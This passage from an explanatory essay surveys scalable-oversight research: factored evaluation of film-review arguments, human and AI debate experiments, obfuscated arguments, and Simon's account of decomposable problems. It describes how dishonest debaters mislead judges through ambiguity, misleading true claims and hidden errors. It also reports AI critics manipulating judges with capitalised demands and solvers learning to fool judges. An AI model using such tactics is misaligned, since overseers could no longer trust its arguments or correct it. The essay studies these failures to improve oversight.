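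Suppose a false argument has three sound steps and one flawed one, and judges pass the flawed step with probability 0.6. This argument passes with probability $0.6 \times 0.8^3 \approx 0.31$, so the rule is only about a third more likely to accept the sound argument than the false one. Adding the same number of sound steps to both arguments would make each less likely to pass but would not change the ratio of their probabilities. If judges pass sound steps with probability $q$ and the flawed step with probability $b$, that ratio is $q/b$ for arguments of any length.

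Longer arguments thus need much more reliable judges. Saunders and colleagues hoped that trees of depth 5 would eventually handle a larger set of claims than trees of depth 2. If every claim in a depth-5 tree rests on three others, the tree has $1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121$ steps. To accept a sound argument of that size even half the time, judges would have to pass each sound step with a probability of about 99.4%.

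That calculation would be unfair if it were based on the steps staying equally difficult. A deeper tree is meant to make each step simpler, so that judges pass more of the sound steps and catch more of the flawed ones. But the experiment shows no sign of this yet, because depth 2 was not clearly better than depth 1.

### Whose judgement to take

Saunders and colleagues found that judges disagreed widely about nearly every step. They had expected only occasional errors, which ensembling would smooth out. Because of this disagreement, the scores depend heavily on how one combines the judgements, as three settings for the same depth-2 trees show.

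| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 50th | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The second row accepts three more true claims than the first, and at least seven more false ones. (Its precision implies eight false acceptances, though Saunders and colleagues count nine in their discussion.) The third row has the highest threshold, but it is no more precise than the second and accepts half as many true claims.

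With about seven judgements per step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest judgement, so the setting in the first row accepts a step unless a judge considers it very unlikely. This works better than taking the median because the judges were inclined to believe what they read. Their average credence was above 50% for most steps, including steps supporting false claims. A single judge who noticed a problem made little difference to the average, but was often right. Ten trees contained a step whose 25th-percentile judgement was below 25%, and nine of those ten had a false main claim. The other 16 false claims had no such step.

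The table below uses an imaginary example to show why a vote can help less than expected. A single judge passes 80% of sound steps and 60% of flawed ones, as before. In the last row, seven judges check each step, and any one of them can veto it by objecting strongly. Each judge objects strongly to 3% of sound steps and 15% of flawed ones. The judges act independently, and half the claims are true.

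| How a step passes | Sound step passes | Flawed step passes | Sound four-step argument passes | Argument with one flawed step passes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts it | 80% | 60% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| At least three of five accept it | 94% | 68% | 79% | 57% | 58% |
| None of seven objects strongly | 81% | 32% | 43% | 17% | 72% |

A majority vote strengthens whatever tendency the judges already have. It nearly doubles the share of sound arguments that pass. But most judges also accept the flawed step, so the share of false arguments that pass nearly doubles too, and precision hardly changes. The veto loses the gain in recall but improves precision, provided that strong objections to sound steps are rare.

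AI systems that check mathematical proofs show the same pattern. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a language model check each proof several times. Taking the majority verdict made almost no difference, but rejecting a proof as soon as any check found an error kept improving the results as they added checks. Their best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the checker, it raised the share of flawed proofs caught from roughly 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 86%.

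Such a rule is only as reliable as the objections. Huang and colleagues read 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini had rejected a proof that human graders had marked correct. In 10 of them, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed, and in only 4 was the objection nonsense. For a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. Ought's judges explained each judgement in writing, so in a later experiment someone could have read the objections and discarded the bad ones before applying the veto.

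A veto also becomes stricter as the number of judges grows. If each judge strongly objects to 3% of sound steps, a sound step survives four judges 89% of the time but twelve judges only 69% of the time. Saunders and colleagues did not fix how many people judged each step, so at the 1st percentile some steps were held to a stricter test than others only because more people had judged them.

### Evidence that isn't there

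Saunders and colleagues examined the nine false claims that passed at the middle setting (25th percentile, 50% threshold) to see why they got through. In eight, judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing, and in eight, individual steps were too complex. Seven had both problems, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. In fact, the reviewer was glad that the film's artistic treatment of history had spread. According to the four subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's political view of Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism, described the charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. These subclaims were all relevant and plausible, and together they sound like the main claim.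 The judge had to notice that none of them linked the reviewer's excitement about the film's spread to its political message.

The rebuttals couldn't help, because they had to be quotations. Reviewers don't write down everything they aren't pleased about, so the second expert had no sentence to quote. Saunders and colleagues proposed letting rebuttals contain their own claims, supported by quotations. Someone could then write that no subclaim mentions the spread of the political message.

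This difficulty is even more pronounced in language models. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested three models by having them compare an original poem with an altered copy. All three scored nearly 99.5% at finding inserted lines, but between 30% and 74% at finding removed ones. Models have improved since, but the difference between the two tasks is more interesting than the scores. Putting a marker wherever a line was missing improved performance considerably, which suggests that the models struggled because there was nothing to look at where a line had been removed.

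That test was easier in one respect, because the models had the complete original beside the copy. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), the reviewers had to correct lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary tasks without an original to compare them with. Two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries that the experimenters had planted, but restored only 10% and 15% of the correct entries that they had deleted. The largest model restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for every list that was already correct.

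Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a partial remedy while testing how well AI judges check doctors' notes against transcripts of consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error. When the error was an added or altered fact, eight judge designs gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting a tie as half. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the judge eight times and combining the scores added only about four percentage points, because repeated judgments tend to overlook the same gap.

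Detection improved when Fox and colleagues had the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. With enough room to reason, this judge caught 37% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6% of complete notes. The best of the ordinary scoring designs caught 8% at about the same rate of false alarms. The improvement is large, but the judge still missed nearly two thirds of the incomplete notes.

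Ought's judges could have used the same trick. Before looking at any subclaims, someone could have listed what the claim about the banned film requires: that the reviewer was glad, that the gladness was about the film's spread, and that it was about the political statement in particular. Other judges could then have looked for a subclaim matching each requirement, and they would have found none for the third. Checking for each listed requirement is easier than noticing that something is missing. But somebody still has to make a complete list, because if a requirement is left out, the judges won't know to look for it.

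People and models may overlook missing evidence for different reasons. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught a quarter to a third of both omissions and other errors. Those doctors knew what such a message should contain, whereas Ought's judges knew nothing about the film except what they read in the tree.

### Steps that are small but not simple

A short step in an argument can still be hard to judge. Ought's judges saw only a few hundred characters of text, which were sometimes misleading. From these they had to weigh quotations against rebuttals and consider the exact wording of a claim.

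One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. Its supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Someone who reads only these will reasonably think of teenagers. But the reviewer was using "kids" and "brats" to mock adults in their twenties, as various remarks elsewhere in the review suggest, including one that a member of the group is a college graduate. Saunders and colleagues describe such cases with two conditional probabilities. If $S$ is the claim, $q$ the quotation and $t$ the full text of the review, then

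$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

A judge who sees only the quotation is therefore right to think the claim is probably true, even though a reader of the whole review would be right to reject it. A more careful judge, or a vote among a hundred careful judges, would produce the same mistake. The second expert has to supply the missing context, but it may be scattered across a 5,000-character review, and a rebuttal quotation was limited to 200 characters. In some trees, 300 characters would have been enough. Saunders and colleagues list ambiguous or figurative quotations as a cause in three of the nine false acceptances, separately from missing evidence and complexity, but all three causes involve what a judge can't see.

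One solution is to give the judge more context for each step, as long as it is the right context. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite mathematical proofs as blocks, each stating its premises, its conclusion and the reasoning between them. The model then checks one block at a time, assuming that the results the block relies on are correct. In one competition proof, an early result showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step used this result as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign. With the premise and the step side by side, the checker caught the unsupported inference. Ought's judges missed the same kind of error in the claim about the banned film.

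On 16 research-level proofs that mathematicians had refereed, this method found 66% of the known errors in a single run, while a model that read each proof whole found 54%, with almost equal precision. On competition proofs, grading the original steps in isolation, without rewriting them, gave worse results than the full method. So each step needs to state its premises as well as be short. Another model reads the objections to all the blocks and decides which are serious, whereas under Ought's weakest-link rule any failed step made the whole argument fail. However, the model that rewrites the proof has to read all of it, so the method divides only the checking. Film reviews are harder to rewrite this way because irony and tone have no premises to list.

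### True claims that failed

At the same setting, the rule also rejected 12 true claims. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees, such as choosing a vague claim or a needlessly specific subclaim, contributed to eight of these. Better quality control could presumably have prevented many of them.

Six of the rejected claims had ambiguous or indirect evidence, which is a more serious difficulty. In one review, a paragraph follows a decent woman named Ruth through encounters with a racist patient at the nursing home where she works, a traffic jam behind a truck belching smoke, and a stranger in a bar who spoils the end of her novel. The paragraph gives the impression that the film is good, but no single sentence conveys much about its quality, and quotations of 200 characters can't reproduce the effect. Saunders and colleagues expected larger trees to help by leaving room to discuss such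 nuances. Someone would still have to describe what the paragraph does as a whole, and a judge who had read only part of it would have to trust that description.

### Whether the task or the method failed

The film-review scores are not a reliable estimate of how factored evaluation would perform elsewhere. The experts were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose, and they chose claims that depth-2 trees could support well. The claims also stayed close to the text, because small trees can't support distant inferences. Ought changed the judges' instructions slightly during the experiment, and many judges saw more than one step of the same tree. Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judges who said it had influenced them. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged all of these limitations and called the analysis exploratory. Some features of the experiment probably made the task easier,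 which makes the mediocre results more discouraging, but others, such as unclear instructions and quotation-only rebuttals, probably made it harder.

Evans (2020) announced the results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. In the only comment, Wei Dai said the experiments did not seem very conclusive and asked whether this was the final update.

By 2022 Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant, and Ought's staff looked back on the earlier work in a public question-and-answer session, Ought's *AMA*. They said that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. They had wondered whether to factor reasoning about essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, they could not tell whether the mechanism didn't work or whether a simpler task would have tested it more fairly.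 Their findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". With Elicit they at least knew which tasks they wanted to divide, such as finding out whether a study was double-blind by asking whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo.

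## Errors that no single step reveals: the debate experiments

Ought's film-review judges read finished arguments, and neither expert could step in when a judge was about to overlook something. In a debate, an honest expert can respond and point the judge to the flawed step. A team at OpenAI tested this in the second half of 2019, with people in every role. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between two people who understood a physics question well, in front of a judge who didn't. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other tried to win with a worse one.

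The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because the cube pushes aside its own weight in water and then melts into that much water. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. At a lower rate, even one better than guessing, an AI system trained on the judges' decisions would presumably learn any dishonest strategy that often won.

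In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Online crowdworkers tended to rush, so the team brought in better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on one.

### A rule for each trick

One reason was that dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. When an honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied from place to place, the opponent asked what "varying" meant and added an unrelated question. The judge then had trouble keeping track of which objections were still unanswered.

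To address this problem, the team structured the debate. Each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims, and the opponent objects to particular claims. The next round covers only one disputed claim, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Both debaters write at the same time and must make their own arguments, because honest debaters tended to do badly when they only attacked the other side's framing of the problem.

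Structuring the debates made another trick easier. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that together suggested something false, and the honest debater, who had to challenge one of them, had no false claim to challenge. Ought's claim about the banned film misled its judges in much the same way. The team therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given everything claimed so far. An honest debater could choose to argue about that question and explain why the claims didn't support the conclusion.

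Ambiguity was harder to deal with. One debate was about a floating iceberg with air trapped inside. The dishonest debater argued that once the air escapes, "the iceberg sinks lower in the water", which raises its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) and makes the water spill over. If "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it spill over, but there is no such increase. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the challenge. The judge couldn't just penalise vague wording, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters has to be vague too.

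The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent made when the opponent wrote the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument was later attacked. If it says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the phrase includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the contradiction to the judge.

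AI models are easy to copy for cross-examination, but human debaters needed a substitute for copying. In one version, a debater surprised by an answer about a term can return to the point where the opponent first used it and continue the debate differently from there. In another, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that point answers in the opponent's place. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples and proved that, in an idealised model, it lets debate settle a wider range of problems. The proof assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore find an error in an argument of any length.

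### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes found a limit to this assumption while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. Without friction, the water from both pipes had to travel equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say which step contained the error. Because Barnes was playing both sides, the honest side knew everything the dishonest side knew.

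Barnes and Christiano used the term "obfuscated argument" for a long argument with a fatal error that neither its author nor its opponent can locate, even though both may know that the conclusion is false. In *Debate update* (December 2020), they reported that such arguments seemed possible for every physics question they had been studying.

In general, the debater starts with the answer they have to defend and finds a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has roughly an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should also be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it makes the answer much easier to defend. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, then supports both of these claims in the same way. If the answer is wrong, the argument contains an error somewhere after many repetitions, but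 the debater hasn't had to decide where to put it.

A small example from logic shows why the error becomes harder to find. Suppose $F$ is false, and $A$ is some statement that both debaters consider as likely to be true as false. The dishonest debater argues for $F$ by claiming

$$A \quad\text{and}\quad A \Rightarrow F,$$

where the arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second". Exactly one of these claims is false. If $A$ is true, the error is in the second claim, and if $A$ is false, the error is in the first. The debater can split each claim again using another statement that neither side can settle, which gives four claims, still with exactly one false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 are true. An honest debater who has to guess which half contains the error will still be on its track after ten rounds only once in 1,024 debates.

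Barnes and Christiano's other illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes that nobody has published. A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime, using tests that don't reveal its factors. The honest debater presents the result of a test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime and only has to rule out factors up to its square root, because the smaller of two factors can't be larger than that. The argument picks a point $X$ in this range and claims that

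1. there is no prime factor below $X$, and
2. there is no prime factor between $X$ and the square root.

The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. But to reliably tell which one each time the range is divided, the debater would have to be able to factor the number. When Alice and Bob disagreed about how many primes there are below a billion, Bob could recount each half, so he always knew which half contained the error.

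### What the judge sees

Barnes and Christiano did not expect the RSA example to defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is known to be very hard, so a debater's failure to name a factor is no evidence that none exists. The physics arguments contained no similarly recognizable hard problem for an honest debater to point to.

When a long argument is sound, the honest debater says it is very unlikely to contain an error, and the dishonest debater says it must contain one but can't say where. When the argument is obfuscated, they make much the same claims with the roles reversed. Every step the judge checks in the sound argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one.

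Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater can give clear and consistent answers about every step. More careful judges wouldn't help much either. Ought's judges missed errors because they lacked context or failed to notice a gap, but a judge of an obfuscated argument could understand every step they read and still not come across the false one.

Length alone doesn't show that an argument is dishonest, because honest arguments also become long when an expert has to justify each intuition to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano published two partial trees of honest arguments. Each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded, and a mistake in any one of many nodes could have undermined the conclusion.

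As with Ought's weakest-link rule, small doubts about individual steps compound. If an argument has thirty independent steps, each 96% likely to be correct, the whole argument is only about 29% likely to be correct. In Barnes and Christiano's trees, the largest disagreement about the bottom steps, which a judge evaluates directly, was between roughly 100% and 96%. They found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a step to favour the honest debater.

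A calculation shows where a figure like this comes from. The team scored the debaters' probabilities with a logarithmic rule, which heavily penalises unjustified certainty. Suppose the honest debater gives a step 99.9% and the opponent gives it 96%. A judge whose own probability is $p$ favours the honest debater only if

$$p \ln\frac{0.999}{0.96} + (1-p)\ln\frac{0.001}{0.04} > 0,$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 98.9%. Few laypeople can justifiably be that sure of a sentence about buoyancy after ten minutes.

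A commenter on the post suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that the honest debater could always explain the suspicion. An expert who has worked through many physics problems may distrust an argument because the way it sets up the problem feels messy, and that experience is hard to lay out in steps that a judge can check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes the related point that an AI system's advantage over people probably lies less in computation than in its ability to learn facts that people haven't learned.

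Barnes also said that the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in the arguments. The evidence that obfuscation works therefore consists of examples from a few people who were deliberately looking for ways to break debate. Someone who knew more physics might have found some of the flaws quickly, but the logic and factoring examples don't depend on these debaters' skill.

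### Small arguments and robust ones

If nobody knows where the error is, a judge can only check steps at random. In an argument of 1,000 steps with a single flaw, 50 random checks find the flaw 5% of the time. A judge who started at even odds and found nothing wrong in those 50 steps should put the chance that the argument is sound at only about 51%. Random checking works much better if the argument is shorter, or if it would take many flaws to overturn the conclusion.

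| Steps in the argument | Flaws it takes to overturn the conclusion | Chance that 50 random checks find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100 | over 99% |
| 60 | 1 | 83% |

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or so robust that it stays correct unless it has many flaws. They had hoped that debaters could find the weak point of an argument far too large for anyone to read. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough.

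Iterated amplification has its own equivalent of an obfuscated argument, which is a decomposition tree containing questions that the model can't answer. Barnes pointed out that one can't always distinguish such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it. The problem therefore affects attempts to split up the work of producing an answer as well as the work of evaluating it.

### Writing everything down

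Another commenter proposed that each debater write out their whole argument at the start, in language the judge understands, and that the debaters then quote from each other's text. Barnes agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down.

A later method, doubly-efficient debate, has a similar restriction. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) sets two goals for it: the honest debater should not need much more computation than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements should stay fixed however long the problem is. If two models debated a long contract, a person would read only a small, fixed number of sentences from it. But the debaters have to produce a complete argument that a human could in principle check. For a large piece of software, they would have to document why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer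 any plausible objection in advance.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by no longer requiring the honest opponent to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat these steps with that subclaim until they reach a simple one, which a human judges. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was, and she gains only if she got the direction right.

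Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks to dispute is probably true, so Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she hides the error among ten smaller claims again, his estimate is off by about one point. She gains very little, and Bob's probabilities already imply that her main claim fails. In the original form of debate, Bob would have lost for not finding the flaw, but here Alice has to find a flaw in his probabilities.

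The guarantee has several conditions. An honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim she introduces, and her way of dividing the problem must be stable. Stability means that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

where a small $\rho$ (rho) indicates a stable argument. The 2025 preprint defined stability differently, which caused an error in its main theorem, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it.

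The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. Bob has to adapt to Alice's strategy, and the computation he may need includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but more than a billion for ten, so each step has to contain only a few subclaims.

If an honest Alice has only unstable ways to divide a problem, Bob can defeat her true claim by casting a little doubt on many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer kind of failure, because the protocol rejects a correct answer instead of accepting a wrong one. It still limits the protocol's usefulness. An argument with $q$ steps that must all hold has $\rho = q$, which is as unstable as a simple chain can be. The honest physics arguments were largely of this kind. An explanation of a neural network would be too, if it fails whenever any one component behaves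 differently from what the explanation says.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, made the connection with robustness clearer. In their protocol, Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim for further debate. Say Alice claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support some assumption, and that the assumption counts as justified if a majority do. If there is in fact no majority, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random among the two thirds she cited and finds a false one with probability

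$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac14.$$

This corresponds to $\rho = 4$. If she had claimed that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single mistake would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50.

The savings grow with each level. With 99 subclaims at each step and three levels, the full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. If every step is as stable as the two-thirds example, Bob has at least a 1 in $4^3 = 64$ chance of catching a false claim in each debate, so about 190 repetitions give him a 95% chance of catching it. This guarantee holds for every question, and Bob doesn't need to know Alice's strategy.

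Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts but no information about how they reach them. Within that model, Barnes and Christiano were essentially right that debate can handle only arguments that are small or robust, so progress on delicate arguments would require a different approach. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical proofs and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

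Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover and the estimator in debates about long stories. The models learned almost nothing: the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. But the largest model had only 8 billion parameters, the trees were shallow, and the debates contained no deliberately hidden flaws. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives and the way models learn, but they don't think their result refutes the protocol. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the protocol would resist obfuscation, since these models couldn't yet produce a coherent argument to obfuscate.

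### Debates about stories, science and sums

Most other debate experiments have addressed the easier question of whether hearing two sides helps a judge who knows less than the debaters. Many used long stories that only the debaters could read. If one debater misrepresents a story, the other can usually show this by quoting a passage, so these experiments don't test obfuscated arguments.

The early results were poor. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed people one argument for a correct answer and one for a wrong answer, but this didn't help them answer the questions. The same group found in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) that adding a round of counter-arguments made no difference.

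Longer debates between skilled people worked better. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in a one-sided baseline, where a judge talked to a single expert who defended the wrong answer half the time. In 46% of the judges' mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, so better debaters might raise the judges' accuracy further. When GPT-4 played the experts, debate had no advantage over the baseline.

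Stronger AI debaters brought better results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges of debates between AI models reached 88% accuracy, and AI judges reached 76%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues replaced the stories with unfamiliar topics in science and technology and chose judges so that about half began with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while the one-sided baseline gave no improvement. The gain is real, but 58% isn't far above guessing between two answers and is well below OpenAI's target of 90%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance.

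*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate for its original purpose, as a source of training signals. One model solved competition-style maths problems, a critic argued that each solution was wrong, and a weaker model judged which was right. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

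It is unclear how much the back-and-forth contributes. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that a single opening critique worked as well as a debate with rebuttals when the critic was free to agree with the solution. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, however, an extra round compensated for a weaker judge.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describes critiques in which the critic used bold type and capital letters to demand a verdict against a "catastrophic" flaw. Without a length limit, the critic soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer kept the training stable but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

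## What makes a problem possible to split

Relays, question trees and debates all depend on somebody finding a good way to divide the problem. Ought's staff could not tell whether their methods had failed or they had chosen the wrong tasks. Answering that question requires some idea of which tasks divide well.

When people say that a problem can be split, they may mean any of four things. The problem is divisible if the results of smaller tasks together settle it. The tasks are parallel if no worker has to wait for another's result, and self-contained if a worker can do each one without knowing the larger task. They are independently checkable if someone can score each result without redoing or trusting the rest of the work. A problem must be divisible to have any of the other three properties, but it can easily have some of those without the others.

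Checking a finished Sudoku is easy to split. The grid is correct if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once, so 27 people could check one group each at the same time, without knowing anything else about Sudoku. Filling in the grid is harder to split. Someone who receives a single box with four digits printed in it can fill the other five cells in 120 ways, all of which pass a check for repeated digits, and only the rest of the grid shows which one is right. Nine people could still work in parallel by each trying a different digit in the same empty cell, but each would have to read the whole grid, just as one person working alone would.

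On a production line, a welder needs a drawing and the right parts but doesn't need to know anything about the finished car, and an inspector can measure the weld before painting starts. The work is self-contained and checkable, but the steps for any one car can't be done in parallel, because the body has to be built before it can be painted. With ten stations of a minute each, the first car takes ten minutes, and after that a car comes off the line every minute. Splitting a one-off investigation into stages like these doesn't make it faster, because it has to pass through all of them, as the first car does.

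Ten people can read ten functions of a buggy program at once, but they may miss a bug that lies in how two functions fit together. For example, one function may return a distance in miles while the function that uses it treats it as kilometres. Each matches its own description and passes its own tests, but the program still gives wrong answers because nobody was assigned to check that the two functions agree.

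The cause of stomach ulcers, for example, was still an unsolved research question in 1980. Doctors mostly blamed stress, diet and excess acid. A research manager could have assigned each suspected cause to a separate team, and the teams could have worked in parallel and produced sound results that others could check. The division would still have failed, because a bacterium causes most ulcers and none of the teams would have been looking for one.

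### The safe, the watches and the building

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, gave the classic account of what lets complex things be split cleanly into parts in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagines a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, each dial takes about fifty attempts, for a total of about five hundred.

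Both safes divide into the same ten dials. The defective one is easy to open only because each dial can be checked separately. A less reliable click would still help a great deal. If every dial also clicked at one wrong setting, the safecracker would have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations left to try on the door. Without a door to try them on, the safecracker couldn't tell which one was right.

Simon's other well-known example concerns two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces. Hora first builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and finally joins ten larger units into a watch. That makes 111 small assemblies, and when he is interrupted, he loses only the one he is working on.

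Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. The average number of additions needed to complete an assembly of $n$ parts is

$$\frac{0.99^{-n} - 1}{0.01},$$

which is about 2.3 million for Tempus's thousand parts. For Hora it is 10.6 per assembly, or about 1,170 for all 111. Simon's rougher estimate was that Tempus would take four thousand times as long as Hora. The exact ratio is nearer two thousand, which would still put Tempus out of business.

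Simon applied the same idea to problem solving, with a recognisable partial result as the stable unit. Relay players were interrupted every ten minutes by design. One player's test for prime numbers was a stable unit because the next player could use it as it was. A half-formed idea in the notes was more like Tempus's watch, because each new player had to rebuild it.

Stable units are possible when interactions within each part of a system are strong and interactions between parts are weak. Simon called this near-decomposability. He illustrated it with a building whose outer walls are perfectly insulated. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, after several hours those in the same room will have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ. After several days, the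 temperature will be nearly the same throughout the building.

If $T_i$ is the temperature of cubicle $i$, and $r_{ij}$ measures how easily heat flows between cubicles $i$ and $j$, then

$$\frac{dT_i}{dt} = \sum_j r_{ij}\,(T_j - T_i).$$

The building is nearly decomposable if $r_{ij}$ is large for neighbouring cubicles in the same room and at most some small $\varepsilon$ for cubicles in different rooms. In the short run, each room then behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the other rooms affect it only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough.

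Grouping the cubicles by room saves a lot of work. A hundred cubicles form 4,950 pairs, and someone who knew nothing about the walls might have to consider all of them. If the cubicles are in ten rooms of ten, there are 450 pairs inside rooms and 45 pairs of rooms, or 495 in total. Ten people could each take a room and occasionally share a single temperature for it.

Whether a question can be split also depends on what someone wants to know. Someone can predict a room's temperature an hour from now by studying only that room, but predicting it a month from now requires studying the whole building, because by then even weak heat flow between rooms (a small $\varepsilon$) will have affected it.

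Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems but common in nature, because complex things form much faster from stable parts. This is a reason for optimism about living things and organisations. But he warned in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems without this structure may largely escape our observation and understanding. The systems we know well may therefore divide neatly partly because we failed to understand the others. Simon also had to make an exception for consumer spending, which is strongly linked to nearly every other part of an economy, and a single part like that can spoil an otherwise clean division.

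### What has to cross the boundary

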